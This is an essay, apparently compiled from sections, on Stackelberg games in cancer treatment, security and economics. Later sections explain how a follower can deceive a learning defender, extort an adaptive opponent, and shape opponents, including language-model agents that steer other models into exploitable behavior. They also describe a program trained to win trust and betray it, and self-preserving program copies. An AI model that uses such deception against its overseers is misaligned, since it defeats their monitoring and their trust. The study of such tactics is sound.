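Watson and Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that the resemblance between evolution and learning is more than a metaphor. A neural network learns by making many small changes to the connections between its units and keeping the changes that improve its performance. Selection can change the connections between genes in a similar way, so that these connections come to store patterns from past environments. A lineage might then respond well to new conditions if they share some structure with earlier ones.

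A tumor may already be partly resistant to a drug the patient has never taken if that drug harms cells in the same way as an earlier drug or sets off the same stress response. The physician's advantage is greatest when the new drug attacks a weakness that earlier conditions did not lead the cells to protect.

A lineage can evolve to anticipate patterns from its past, but it cannot reason about a move that breaks them. When Tagkopoulos and colleagues warmed *E. coli* in plenty of oxygen, the bacteria turned down genes they still needed, because a drop in oxygen had usually followed warming.

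*A Nexus between Genetic and Non-Genetic Mechanisms Guides KRAS Inhibitor Resistance* (2023) says that single cells can "anticipate", "learn" and "compute". The changes it describes are responses to stress, and include chemical changes to DNA and new patterns of interaction between proteins. Such changes could let a cell adapt without waiting for selection. That would make the tumor a faster follower, but it would not let the cells respond to a treatment the doctor has planned and not yet given.

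### Could a drug schedule train a tumor?

Cancer treatment is often given repeatedly, so a tumor could in principle evolve a response to the schedule. It would need a signal that reliably comes before the drug. For example, patients take steroids before some chemotherapies to prevent allergic reactions, and the steroid might serve as that signal, as caffeine did for the yeast. If doctors repeatedly alternated two drugs, the first could become a signal for the second.

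Tumors may have enough time to evolve anticipation. If their cells divided once a week, 50 to 150 generations would take about one to three years. In the Moffitt trial, the median time to progression on adaptive abiraterone was long enough for about 145 weekly divisions. But each cycle of that treatment can last for months, so many patients would go through fewer cycles than the yeast did. Chemotherapy every three weeks would reach 5 to 15 cycles in 15 to 45 weeks, but with only about three cell divisions per cycle. The yeast results alone don't show whether the number of cycles or the number of generations matters more.

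Permanent resistance would also have to put cells at a disadvantage. Otherwise, cells that are always resistant should win, as they did in Mitchell's heat experiment. The pauses in adaptive therapy are meant to create that disadvantage, so they could favor cells that switch on their defenses only when a dose is coming. Such cells would avoid most of the disadvantage between doses.

Nivedita and colleagues suggest that such temporary protection helps cells survive long enough to acquire permanent resistance. They discuss cancer but tested only yeast, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the equivalent experiment on cancer cells. Researchers could give one set of cultures a harmless signal before every drug dose and another set the same signal at random times. They would also need to select against permanent resistance between doses. If the signal later protected only the first set, those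 cells would have evolved a response to the schedule.

A tumor cannot evolve to anticipate a treatment sequence that happens only once. If a physician switches from one drug to another for the first time, as in a two-strike treatment, no earlier cycle could have favored cells that prepare for the switch.

Microbial lineages pass through many hosts, so microbes can inherit adaptations to conditions that earlier generations met. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* (2023) describes how the fungus *Candida albicans* responds to glucose by strengthening its defenses against oxidative stress, which improves its fitness during systemic infection. Cancers, however, almost never spread from one person to another. Each tumor starts from the patient's own cells, and whatever it evolves during treatment normally dies with the patient. Doctors can therefore use the same trap on the next patient,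 whose tumor will not have inherited any adaptations from the previous one.

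## What does the leader lose when the follower can plan?

When each side moves only once, the leader does no worse against a follower that can plan than against a tumor. The leader does worse when it has further moves to make, because a planner can prepare for them. In the two-drug trap, the physician's best result falls from 10 to 6 against a planner. A planner can also doubt the leader's promises, so a plan that would have suited the leader may fail. If the follower's members also share a goal, they can do things that natural selection would work against, such as holding back growth.

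### What the leader keeps

Economists designed the Stackelberg model for followers that reason. Firm A gained by leading because B worked out its best response correctly, so a cleverer B would still choose the same output. B can ignore A's payoffs because A has already declared its strategy (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017, *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*).

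Much the same is true of a physician who sets one dose and never changes it. A cell that could plan would have no later change in treatment to prepare for, so its best level of resistance would be the one that evolution eventually reaches. It might get there much sooner, since it would not have to wait for mutants to multiply. The cell's speed, rather than its foresight, would then deprive the patient of the early period when the drug works best.

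### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

Staňková and colleagues compare standard treatment to rock-paper-scissors in which the physician always plays scissors, so the cells evolve rock. To see what planning adds, suppose the game lasts many rounds and both players choose at the same moment in each. The leader gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

One kind of follower plays whatever would have beaten the leader's previous move. If the leader plays scissors every time, this follower plays rock from the second round on, and the leader keeps losing. But a leader who knows the follower's rule can predict each move and beat it. After scissors, the follower will play rock, so the leader plays paper. The follower then plays scissors, so the leader plays rock. The leader wins every round after the first by cycling through scissors, paper and rock.

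A planner that has worked out the cycle predicts each move and beats it. The table gives the leader's average score per round, excluding the first round.

| Leader's strategy | Against a follower that adapts to the last move | Against a planner that knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors, paper, rock, repeated | +1 | −1 |
| Each move at random, with equal chances | 0 | 0 |

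The best score the leader can count on therefore falls from 1 to 0. Random play is safe against both followers, but it gives up everything the leader could win from the one that only adapts. A leader who is unsure which follower it faces should use the cycle if the chance of a planner is below one half. In a long game, it could also try the cycle for a few rounds and switch to random play if it starts losing, although a planner might lose those rounds on purpose.

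Random play protects the leader only because the follower has to choose before seeing the leader's move. If the follower could see each move before choosing, it would win every round, no matter how the leader picked its moves.

### The trap when the follower can plan

In the two-drug trap, trait R gives the cells a payoff of 3 under drug A and 0 under drug B, while trait Q gives them 2 under either drug. Natural selection favors R, and the physician's payoff is 10.

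A follower that can plan chooses Q because 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. If the physician sets the trap anyway, the physician gets 4, which is less than the 6 from containing the tumor, so containment is now the best choice. The follower's foresight lowers the physician's payoff by 4 points, or by 6 if the physician does not realize that the follower can plan.

The follower must also care enough about the future to escape the trap. Suppose it values a payoff under drug B at only a fraction *δ* of the same payoff under drug A. It then compares 3 with 2 + 2*δ*, and chooses Q only if *δ* is above one half. If *δ* is lower, the follower falls into the trap as a tumor does, even though it can plan.

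Short-sighted followers also exist outside biology. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of companies entering a market dominated by an established firm. If the newcomers do not know whether that firm will still be there later, they may take what they can get now. A leader therefore cannot predict how an opponent will behave just from knowing that it can plan.

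### From a control problem to a game

Stein and colleagues describe the leader's task against an evolving follower as an optimal control problem when treatment can change over time. Engineers developed methods for such problems to steer things like rockets. The controller knows a rule for how the system responds and chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the best result. A tumor's response may be complicated and partly random, but it depends only on the tumor's present state and the treatment it has received so far.

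In this picture, the tumor's cells play a game against each other, but for the physician the tumor is more a system to control than a player, and calling it an opponent is mostly a convenience.

The difference matters when the follower can plan. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that governments cannot steer an economy as an engineer steers a rocket, because people act partly on what they expect the government to do later. They had set out to show that control methods would work when people have rational expectations, but concluded the opposite.

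Their argument needs only two periods. Let the leader's actions be *m*₁ and *m*₂, the follower's responses *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the leader's score *S*. By the second period, *r*₁ is in the past. The leader therefore chooses *m*₂ by weighing its direct effect on *S* and its effect through *r*₂. At the best choice, these cancel:

∂*S*/∂*m*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*r*₂)(∂*r*₂/∂*m*₂) = 0.

A leader making the whole plan at the start has one more thing to consider, because the follower may choose *r*₁ with *m*₂ in mind. The left-hand side therefore gains the term

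(∂*r*₁/∂*m*₂) × (∂*S*/∂*r*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*r*₂)(∂*r*₂/∂*r*₁)).

The first factor is how much the follower's first response changes with the leader's second action. For a tumor it is zero, because cells cannot respond to a drug they have not yet received. The two conditions are then the same, so a physician who recalculates halfway through treatment will find that the original plan is still best, if nothing unexpected has happened. If the follower can plan, the factor may not be zero, and the leader's best plan can stop being best as soon as the follower has made its first move. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

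The yeast that evolved to treat caffeine as a warning was still responding to the past rather than planning. Kydland and Prescott make the same distinction for people, writing that control theory would be the right tool if everyone formed expectations mechanically from past prices. A tumor that evolved to anticipate a drug schedule would be harder to control, but the physician would still be solving a control problem.

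Control theorists had encountered related difficulties a few years earlier. Basar and Olsder (1980) credit Simaan and Cruz, and Chen and Cruz, with introducing Stackelberg games that unfold over time to control theory. In *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, Simaan and Cruz (1973) used a small two-stage game to illustrate how hard it is to find the leader's strategy when each move can depend on the current state of the game.

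### Promises that a planner will not believe

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody live. It could announce that it will never build levees there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But once people have built houses there, the best policy is to protect them. People who foresee this build their houses, and the government then builds the levees. It would have done better with a law against building on the plain.

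The government in this story considers all the future effects of each decision it makes. But by the time it decides about the levees, it has no reason to care how expectations of that decision influenced the people who built the houses.

The same thing can happen in the trap if the physician can also stop after drug A and leave the tumor alone. Suppose that R cells would then gain another 3 and Q cells another 2, and that a tumor of R cells causes harm so slowly that leaving it alone is worth 8 to the physician.

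A planner that trusted the physician to stop would choose R, for a total of 6 instead of 4. Among plans that don't involve chance, "drug A, then stop" is therefore the best one the physician could announce, worth 8 to the physician compared with 6 for containment. But once the tumor consists of R cells, the physician can score 10 by using drug B instead of stopping. The planner expects this and chooses Q. The physician expects that choice, and so settles for containment and scores 6.

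Here the physician would be better off if drug B were not available. The planner chooses Q whenever it puts the chance that the physician will use drug B above two thirds, so it does not need to be certain. Kydland and Prescott say that the problem arises even when the follower can only partly predict the leader's policy.

None of this affects a physician treating a real tumor. Cells cannot respond to promises or anticipate treatment, so the physician loses nothing by planning to use drug B from the start.

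A leader facing a follower that can plan may need a way to commit itself to what it announces. In *Stackelberg Games with the Third Party*, Jiang, Wei and Xue (2024) study a market like that of firms A and B. Once the follower has settled on its output, the leader is tempted to produce less than it announced. They suggest that an outside body, such as an industry association, could hold a deposit from the leader and penalize it for breaking its word. The follower would have to trust that body, which may be hard to arrange between enemies.

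### Looking only a few moves ahead

Some followers fall between natural selection and a perfect planner: they look some distance ahead and then guess. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) studied how much a leader can gain from such a follower. Their follower looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each position it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the highest average score. The leader can plan to the end of the game and knows how the follower scores positions. Kroer and Sandholm treat evolution as a follower that looks one move ahead.

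An extended version of the trap shows why the number of moves matters. Suppose the physician has a third drug, C, and the cells have a third possible trait, S. The cells keep whichever trait evolves under drug A.

| Trait | Payoff under drug A | Payoff under drug B | Payoff under drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A follower that considers only drug A chooses R, and drug B eliminates it. One that looks two drugs ahead chooses Q and survives drug B, but drug C eliminates it. Only a follower that looks at all three chooses S. So a leader can still trap a follower that plans, if the leader plans further ahead and has enough moves left.

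Kroer and Sandholm tested their followers in two small poker games with hidden cards. One was Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. The other had two kings, two jacks and two rounds of betting. They began with an unusually well-informed follower, which knew exactly what each position would be worth if both sides played an equilibrium from there on.

In Kuhn poker, a leader who moved first could still exploit this follower when it looked only one move ahead. The follower's scores were correct for a leader who played the equilibrium, but the leader could play something else. When the follower looked two moves ahead, the leader's extra gain disappeared, and the follower did as well as the game allows against perfect play.

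Kroer and Sandholm then added random errors to the scores the follower uses to judge future positions. In Kuhn poker, the leader's winnings rose steadily as the errors grew, whether the follower looked one move ahead or two. In the larger game, the follower did much better looking two moves ahead than one while the errors were small, but this advantage shrank as the errors grew.

Looking further ahead still helped in a version where the follower knew the true value of every final outcome and made mistakes only about positions along the way. This was probably because it brought more of the final outcomes into view. But Kroer and Sandholm report a counterexample in which limited lookahead does not protect the follower, even with perfect scores.

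These games are tiny, so the results cannot show how many moves ahead an opponent of a physician or a security team would have to look. They do suggest that a leader should consider how well an opponent can judge distant positions, as well as how far ahead it can look.

A follower that looks further ahead also makes the leader's best strategy harder to compute. A computer can find that strategy efficiently, even in large games, if the follower has no hidden information to deal with, looks one move ahead and settles ties by a fixed rule. If the follower looks two or more moves ahead, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Hidden information can also make the problem NP-hard. Kroer and Sandholm's program solved most versions of the larger poker game, which has 199 positions, in under two seconds, but could not solve a game with 1,935 positions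 within two hours.

The leader in these experiments also had the advantage of knowing the follower's scoring rule exactly. Kroer and colleagues later relaxed this assumption. Their leader knows only a range for each score and picks the strategy with the best worst-case outcome across those ranges.

### When both sides look ahead

A follower's foresight can also affect who leads. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, studied games in which every player looks a limited number of moves ahead. When two firms compete on output and one looks further ahead, the Stackelberg equilibrium can emerge with that firm as the leader, even if neither has the right to move first. By the same logic, a physician or defender who goes first but plans less far ahead than the opponent could end up in the follower's position.

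If both firms look two moves ahead, neither gains an advantage over the other. Each produces more because it expects the other to cut back in response. Mirrokni and colleagues found that the two firms together then produce 12.5% more than two myopic firms would. Firms A and B would each produce 45 instead of 40. The price would fall from 40 to 30, which benefits customers, but each firm's profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,350.

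The effect of looking ahead depends on the game. In one kind of auction for online advertisements, myopic bidding can lead to arbitrarily poor results for the participants as a whole, and looking two moves ahead prevents this. In some resource-sharing games, the reverse is true. We therefore cannot assume that a follower always benefits from looking further ahead, particularly when its opponent does the same.

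### What coordination adds

A tumor lacks foresight, and its cells have no common purpose. A follower could have either without the other. Kroer and Sandholm touch on this distinction when they discuss leaders who misjudge a follower. A single clever follower might exploit the leader's mistake, but several separate followers might have to cooperate to do so.

Selfish competition leads to an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), but the population might do better with a different strategy. Stein and colleagues mention the Hawk-Dove game, in which individuals either fight over a resource or share it. They would do best if they all shared, but selection generally produces a mixture of fighters and sharers.

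Selfishness does not always hurt a population of cancer cells. In the constant-dose model, selfish cells already make the tumor as large as the dose allows, so coordinating on any other level of resistance would only shrink it. Coordination matters more when the cells' behavior affects what the physician does next.

In the Moffitt trial, for example, doctors restarted abiraterone once the tumor had grown back. Suppose a tumor consists of two cell lineages, and the doctor will give the drug if either grows. The table shows hypothetical payoffs for one lineage.

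| | The other lineage waits | The other lineage grows |
|---|---|---|
| This lineage waits | 3 | 0 |
| This lineage grows | 4 | 1 |

Each lineage does better by growing, whatever the other does, so both grow and each gets 1. If both had waited, the physician would have withheld the drug and each would have got 3. Foresight alone does not solve this problem, because a lineage could know that growth will bring back the drug and still do better by growing. If the two shared a goal, they would compare their combined payoffs, which are 6 if both wait, 4 if only one waits and 2 if neither does, and both would wait.

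A tumor that stayed small on its own might be good news for a patient. It would be less reassuring if its cells could coordinate, because they could start growing again whenever growth looked more likely to succeed.

Natural selection makes such restraint unstable, even if no cell decides to break the agreement. If a billion cells only replace themselves while one mutant's descendants increase by 3% a day, there will be a billion of those descendants after about 700 days, unless something stops them.

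Coordinated followers could also sacrifice some of their members. In the two-drug trap, suppose R cells triple each generation under drug A while Q cells only double. If the tumor starts with equal numbers of each, Q cells make up less than 2% of it after ten generations and about 0.03% after twenty. As in two-strike therapy, the tumor loses the cells it will need under the second drug. Cells with a shared goal and some foresight could prevent this if some R cells stopped dividing to leave room for Q cells, even though the R cells would gain nothing and drug B would kill them anyway.

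Selfish planners might manage some of what a group with a shared goal could do. Stein and colleagues note that cooperation can evolve when the same individuals meet repeatedly, or when they do not interact at random. Mirrokni and colleagues found that players sharing the cost of a network could end up cooperating because they looked ahead, without any mechanism to coordinate them.

Coordination also has drawbacks for the follower. A tumor's variety protects it, since a treatment that kills most of its cells may miss a few unusual ones. Identical copies that reason the same way would tend to make the same mistake, so a trap that worked on one might work on all of them.

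Identical copies also don't necessarily share a goal. If each of two copies of a program tries to keep itself running, their goals differ, and they would compete if only one could stay on a computer. Copies that did share a goal would have to preserve it as they multiplied. If a change during copying made one copy spread faster at the others' expense, that version would become more common, as a fast-growing mutant does in a tumor.

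## What if the follower can model and mislead the leader?

A leader usually has to learn how the follower responds by watching what it does. A follower that knows this can act in ways that teach the leader something false. In some security games, the follower's best deception leaves the leader no better off than if it had learned nothing. The follower can do even more harm by dropping the deception at the right moment. A leader that keeps adjusting to the follower's latest behavior may also become the follower itself, if its opponent understands those adjustments.

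None of this arises with a tumor, whose response to a test dose may be hard to read but is not meant to deceive.

### Posing as a different attacker

A defender has one guard for two sites and loses 2 if an attacker hits the unguarded one. A successful attack gains the attacker 3 at site 1 and 1 at site 2. If the attacker hits the guarded site, neither side gains or loses anything. The attacker can find out how often the defender guards each site, but not where the guard is today.

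If the defender knows the attacker's values, it guards site 1 with probability 3/4. An attack on site 1 then earns the attacker 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average, and an attack on site 2 earns the same, 1 × 3/4 = 0.75. We can assume the attacker chooses site 1, which is better for the defender, because the defender could make site 1 the more profitable target by guarding it very slightly less. The defender then loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 on average.

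Now suppose the defender has to infer the attacker's values from its past attacks.

| What the defender believes | Chance of guarding site 1 | Site attacked | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 3 and 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal values, and the attacker keeps up the pose | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3, and the attacker keeps up the pose | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
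| 1 and 3, and the attacker drops the pose | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Nothing: the defender ignores the evidence | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Pretending to prefer site 2 helps the attacker only if it eventually attacks site 1, which reveals the deception because an attacker that really preferred site 2 would attack there. The trick may therefore work only once, but that may be enough if a single attack does lasting damage. The attacker can pretend to value the sites equally indefinitely, because an attacker with those values would be just as willing to attack site 1.

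Guarding each site half the time loses 1 whatever the attacker wants. This is the defender's maximin strategy, the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the evidence points to values of 1 and 3, and the defender believes with probability *h* that these are real, and otherwise that the attacker is faking them and about to stop. Acting on the evidence loses 1.5 − *h* on average, so it beats ignoring the evidence only if *h* is above one half. A defender who strongly suspected a lie could do better than ignoring the evidence by assuming the reverse of what it saw, but an attacker that expected this could behave honestly.

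Posing also lowers the attacker's immediate payoff. Suppose there are two rounds, and the defender starts by guarding each site half the time. Attacking site 2 earns the attacker 0.5 instead of 1.5, a sacrifice of 1. If that attack convinces the defender that the values are 1 and 3, the attacker earns 2.25 in the second round instead of 0.75. The lie is worthwhile if the attacker values a second-round payoff at more than two thirds of an equal payoff in the first round. Natural selection would not produce that sacrifice. An attacker that could plan but had no model of the defender would not make it either, because it would not know that the defender would learn from the first attack.

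### How much a learning leader can lose

The example is adapted, with new numbers, from one by Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. They studied security games with any number of sites and guards, and proved that an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play its own maximin strategy, which the defender could have worked out without studying the attacker. The attacker can usually do this by posing as an enemy that gains exactly what the defender loses. Nguyen and Xu (2019) proved essentially the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

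Both proofs assume that the attacker can imitate any set of values, and that the defender adopts whichever strategy is best against the values it has learned. They also leave out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning, and assume that it keeps acting on the false values afterward. Gan and colleagues note that an attacker could gain more by reverting to its true values, but they exclude this case because the defender would notice. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the loss of 1.5 in the two-site example.

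In Nguyen and Xu's example with three targets, the defender guards each target a third of the time when the attacker is honest, and the attacker earns 1/3 by attacking the third target. The attacker's best lie makes the defender leave that target unguarded, and the attacker then earns 1.

The damage from deception depends on which types the attacker can imitate. In Gan and colleagues' simulations, the attacker could imitate any of 100 randomly generated types, and the defender usually lost very little by ignoring the possibility of deception. The loss became large when the attacker could also imitate a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. Nguyen and Xu also found that losses grew with the range of values the attacker could fake. A defender who can use independent knowledge of the attacker to rule out some false types is therefore much safer.

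*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis beyond security. One of its examples works like a wage negotiation. Suppose a job is worth 1 to an employer, and a contractor has another offer worth 0.1. An employer who knew this would pay 0.1 and keep 0.9. If the contractor always behaves as though the other offer were worth 0.99, the employer pays 0.99 and keeps 0.01. The contractor's proportional gain from exaggerating grows without limit as the real offer approaches zero.

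However, Birmpas and colleagues proved that the leader's losses are limited as long as the follower keeps up its pose. Such a follower can bring about exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its maximin payoff. In the two-site example, that payoff is a loss of 1, so the defender can lose more only if the attacker drops its pose.

### When a lie does no harm

Nguyen and Xu point out that an attacker whose real interests are exactly opposed to the defender's has no reason to lie in these games. The defender already plays its maximin strategy against such an attacker, so lying cannot get the attacker a better result. Deception helps when the attacker has other preferences that the defender could otherwise exploit.

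A follower's lie can even help both sides. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the leader commits first. An honest follower would defect whatever the leader did, so the leader defects too and each loses 2. If the follower acts as though it valued mutual cooperation, the leader can safely cooperate, and each loses only 1. For this to last, the follower has to keep cooperating even when it could gain by defecting.

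A leader does not always do best with an accurate model of the follower. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) studied a leader that revises its model of the follower partway through a game. In some cases, the leader did better over the whole game by starting with a wrong model than by knowing the truth throughout. This is partly because of time inconsistency. If the leader will change its plan partway through anyway, a wrong model can happen to produce better early moves.

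### Making honesty the better choice

A defender can discourage lies by changing how it uses what it learns. In the two-site example, suppose the defender concludes that the attacker values both sites equally. It then guards site 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. An attacker that values the sites equally would now attack site 2, so a liar must do the same to avoid revealing the lie. The liar earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by being honest. If the attacker does value the sites equally, the defender loses only 0.02 by making this change.

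This adjustment stops only one lie. An attacker could instead pretend to value site 1 at 1.1 and site 2 at 1. The defender would then guard site 1 with probability 0.52, and the attacker could keep attacking it and earn 1.43. The defender therefore needs a policy, a rule fixed in advance for responding to anything it might learn.

Gan, Xu and colleagues show how well this can work with a poacher whose preferences depend on which of two equally likely sets of black-market prices applies. If poachers were honest, the defender would score 0.25 on average. If the defender ignores the possibility of deception, one kind of poacher imitates the other and the defender scores 0. With the best policy, neither kind gains by lying and the defender scores 0.2475.

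A policy is a commitment that sometimes requires the defender to choose a response slightly worse than the best one against the attacker it believes it faces. If the attacker expects the defender to abandon the policy in those cases, the attacker again has a reason to lie.

Computing a good policy can also be harder for the leader than computing a good lie is for the follower. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that in leader-follower games generally, even finding a policy close to the best is NP-hard. In Birmpas and colleagues' model, a follower that knows the leader's payoffs can compute its best lie efficiently. The leader's task becomes tractable if the policy can choose among outcomes at random and has to make honesty the follower's best choice. For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan, Guo and colleagues also found an efficient method for computing the best policy by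 their measure, which compares the defender's score with what it would have scored against an honest attacker.

Another remedy is for the leader to react more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) considers followers that accept a loss now to mislead the leader later. If the leader delays acting on each observation, a follower that cares less about the distant future gains less by lying. In the two-round example, the attacker loses 1 by posing and gains 1.5 a round later. If it values each round at 90% of the one before, that gain is worth 1.35, which is more than the loss. If the gain came after four rounds, it would be worth only 0.98. The follower's behavior then stays close to honest, and the leader needs a learning method that tolerates small distortions. This does not work against a follower that is as patient as the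 leader.

A leader may gain nothing by learning from a patient follower's behavior. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about a seller who repeatedly offers a product to the same buyer. If the buyer is patient and strategic, no pricing scheme based on past purchases earns more than charging the best single price every time. This is because a buyer who would pay 10 may refuse a price of 8 to get the seller to lower it.

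Albert and colleagues show that pricing is unusual in this respect. In games with random payoffs, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. This result requires that the leader be able to commit to how it will use what it learns. It is also less reassuring for a defender facing an enemy, because players with random payoffs tend to have some interests in common.

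The effect of manipulation also depends on how much the follower is able to sacrifice. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) put a budget on the follower's departures from its best immediate response, while the leader tries to estimate one number about the follower from noisy observations. With the best learning method, the leader's total loss from not knowing that number grows roughly in proportion to the follower's budget, or to the logarithm of the number of rounds if that is larger. The average loss per round therefore approaches zero if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but not if the budget allows the same distortion in every round. A small budget can help the leader if the follower's manipulation offsets a bias in the leader's learning method.

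### How the follower comes to lead

In the wage example, the employer moves first by making an offer, but the offer depends on a pattern of behavior the contractor settled on earlier. Nguyen and Xu describe a similar case with two players who would rather spend the evening together than apart. The leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. An honest follower would go along to the opera. But if the follower acts as though it will go to the basketball game regardless, the leader's best choice is to go there too. Nguyen and Xu observe that the deception works as a commitment. The follower gains the leader's advantage, even though the leader still announces its choice first.

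The leader and follower can also swap roles without any deception, because they adapt at different speeds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies institutions that score people with an algorithm, and people who change their behavior to get better scores. Researchers usually treat the institution as the leader, but the paper shows that it can become the follower if it updates its algorithm faster than people adapt. In some cases, both sides do better when the institution follows.

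Firms A and B show why the slower side can lead. Suppose A changes its output once a year and B does so every week. B settles on its best response long before A adds up its annual profit. If A tries various outputs and keeps the most profitable, it will arrive at 60, the leader's output, without knowing anything about B. If the firms swapped speeds, B would end up at 60 instead. But slowness alone is not enough, because if A chose the best response to B's last output each year, both firms would end up at 40.

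A tumor that evolved more slowly than its doctor changed drugs would not gain this advantage. If a cell's behavior led to gentler treatment, its neighbors would benefit equally, so selection would not favor that cell. Followers with a shared goal, by contrast, could judge their behavior by how the leader eventually responded to it.

### Extorting an opponent that only adapts

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, showed how far a player can exploit an opponent that adapts without understanding why its payoffs change. Their game has two players and many rounds. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

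One player, the extortioner, commits to a rule based on the previous round:

| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved that rules of this kind force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average scores. For this rule it is

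*s*ₑ − 1 = 3 × (*s*ₒ − 1),

where *s*ₑ is the extortioner's score and *s*ₒ is the opponent's. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner gets three times as much above the score for mutual defection. If the opponent always defects, each gets 1. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73.

An opponent that keeps whichever small changes raise its own score will drift toward always cooperating, and each gain it makes raises the extortioner's score three times as much. An opponent that understands the rule can recognize the ultimatum and refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Refusing lowers the opponent's score by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

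Later work found limits to extortion. When both players use the rule in the table, the equation has to hold in both directions, so each gets only 1. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion does not last in large populations, where extortioners often meet each other. It can do well in a contest between two separate populations, where it benefits the population that evolves more slowly. This fits Zrnic and colleagues' finding that the slower side can lead.

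People also resist extortion. In the experiment Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski reported in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), extortionate computer programs outscored their human opponents, but generous programs earned more overall because people withheld cooperation from the extortioners. In *Outlearning Extortioners* (2023), Chen and Fu identified strategies that lower an extortioner's score when it demands an unfair share. An extortioner that tries to maximize its own score against one of these strategies ends up offering an equal split. The roles have then reversed again, because the extortioner is adapting to a fixed rule.

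### Shaping how an opponent learns

Press and Dyson derived their rules mathematically, but computer programs can learn to influence an opponent in a similar way. Researchers call this opponent shaping. An ordinary learning program adjusts its own settings to raise its score and treats its opponent as part of the environment. The program in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also accounts for what its opponent is about to learn.

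Let each program have one setting, *θ*₁ or *θ*₂, and a score, *V*₁ or *V*₂. An ordinary program 1 adjusts *θ*₁ according to the slope ∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁. Foerster and colleagues' program adds the term

*η* × (∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*θ*₁∂*θ*₂),

where *η* is the size of the opponent's learning steps. The first slope is how much the opponent's setting matters to program 1. The second is how much program 1's setting changes what the opponent learns next. A physician who anticipates resistance adds a similar term when choosing a dose.

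In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while two of the new programs usually learned to cooperate and to answer defection with defection. A more elaborate version that also accounted for the opponent's attempts to influence it gained no significant advantage.

The outcome is less cooperative when only one side can shape how the other learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trained a program over many complete games against opponents that were also learning. The program exploited ordinary learners almost as fully as possible and discovered extortion on its own in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cooperated with a copy of itself.

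More recent methods need less information and computing power. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second slope with a simpler calculation. The program no longer needs access to its opponent's settings, though it still has to estimate how well the opponent is doing. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended shaping to language models, which steered other learning models into exploitable behavior in competitive games and toward coordination in cooperative ones. The games were small, with known payoffs and many repetitions, so the results do not show that a model could do the same to a security team.

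A follower can learn only a limited amount about a leader that acts at random if it observes just a few rounds. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, studied followers that estimate a leader's mixed strategy from its past moves. In their game, the leader wants to be understood, and the leader's loss from being misread shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the error in such estimates typically takes four times as many observations.

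A follower may be able to practice on a model of the leader. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, fitted a neural network to records of people's choices, then trained a second program to manipulate that network. The manipulation also worked on new participants. In one task, a person repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to the program, which moved second and decided how much to give back. When trained to maximize its earnings, the program learned to build up people's trust and then betray it.

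## What still works against an opponent that watches and plans?

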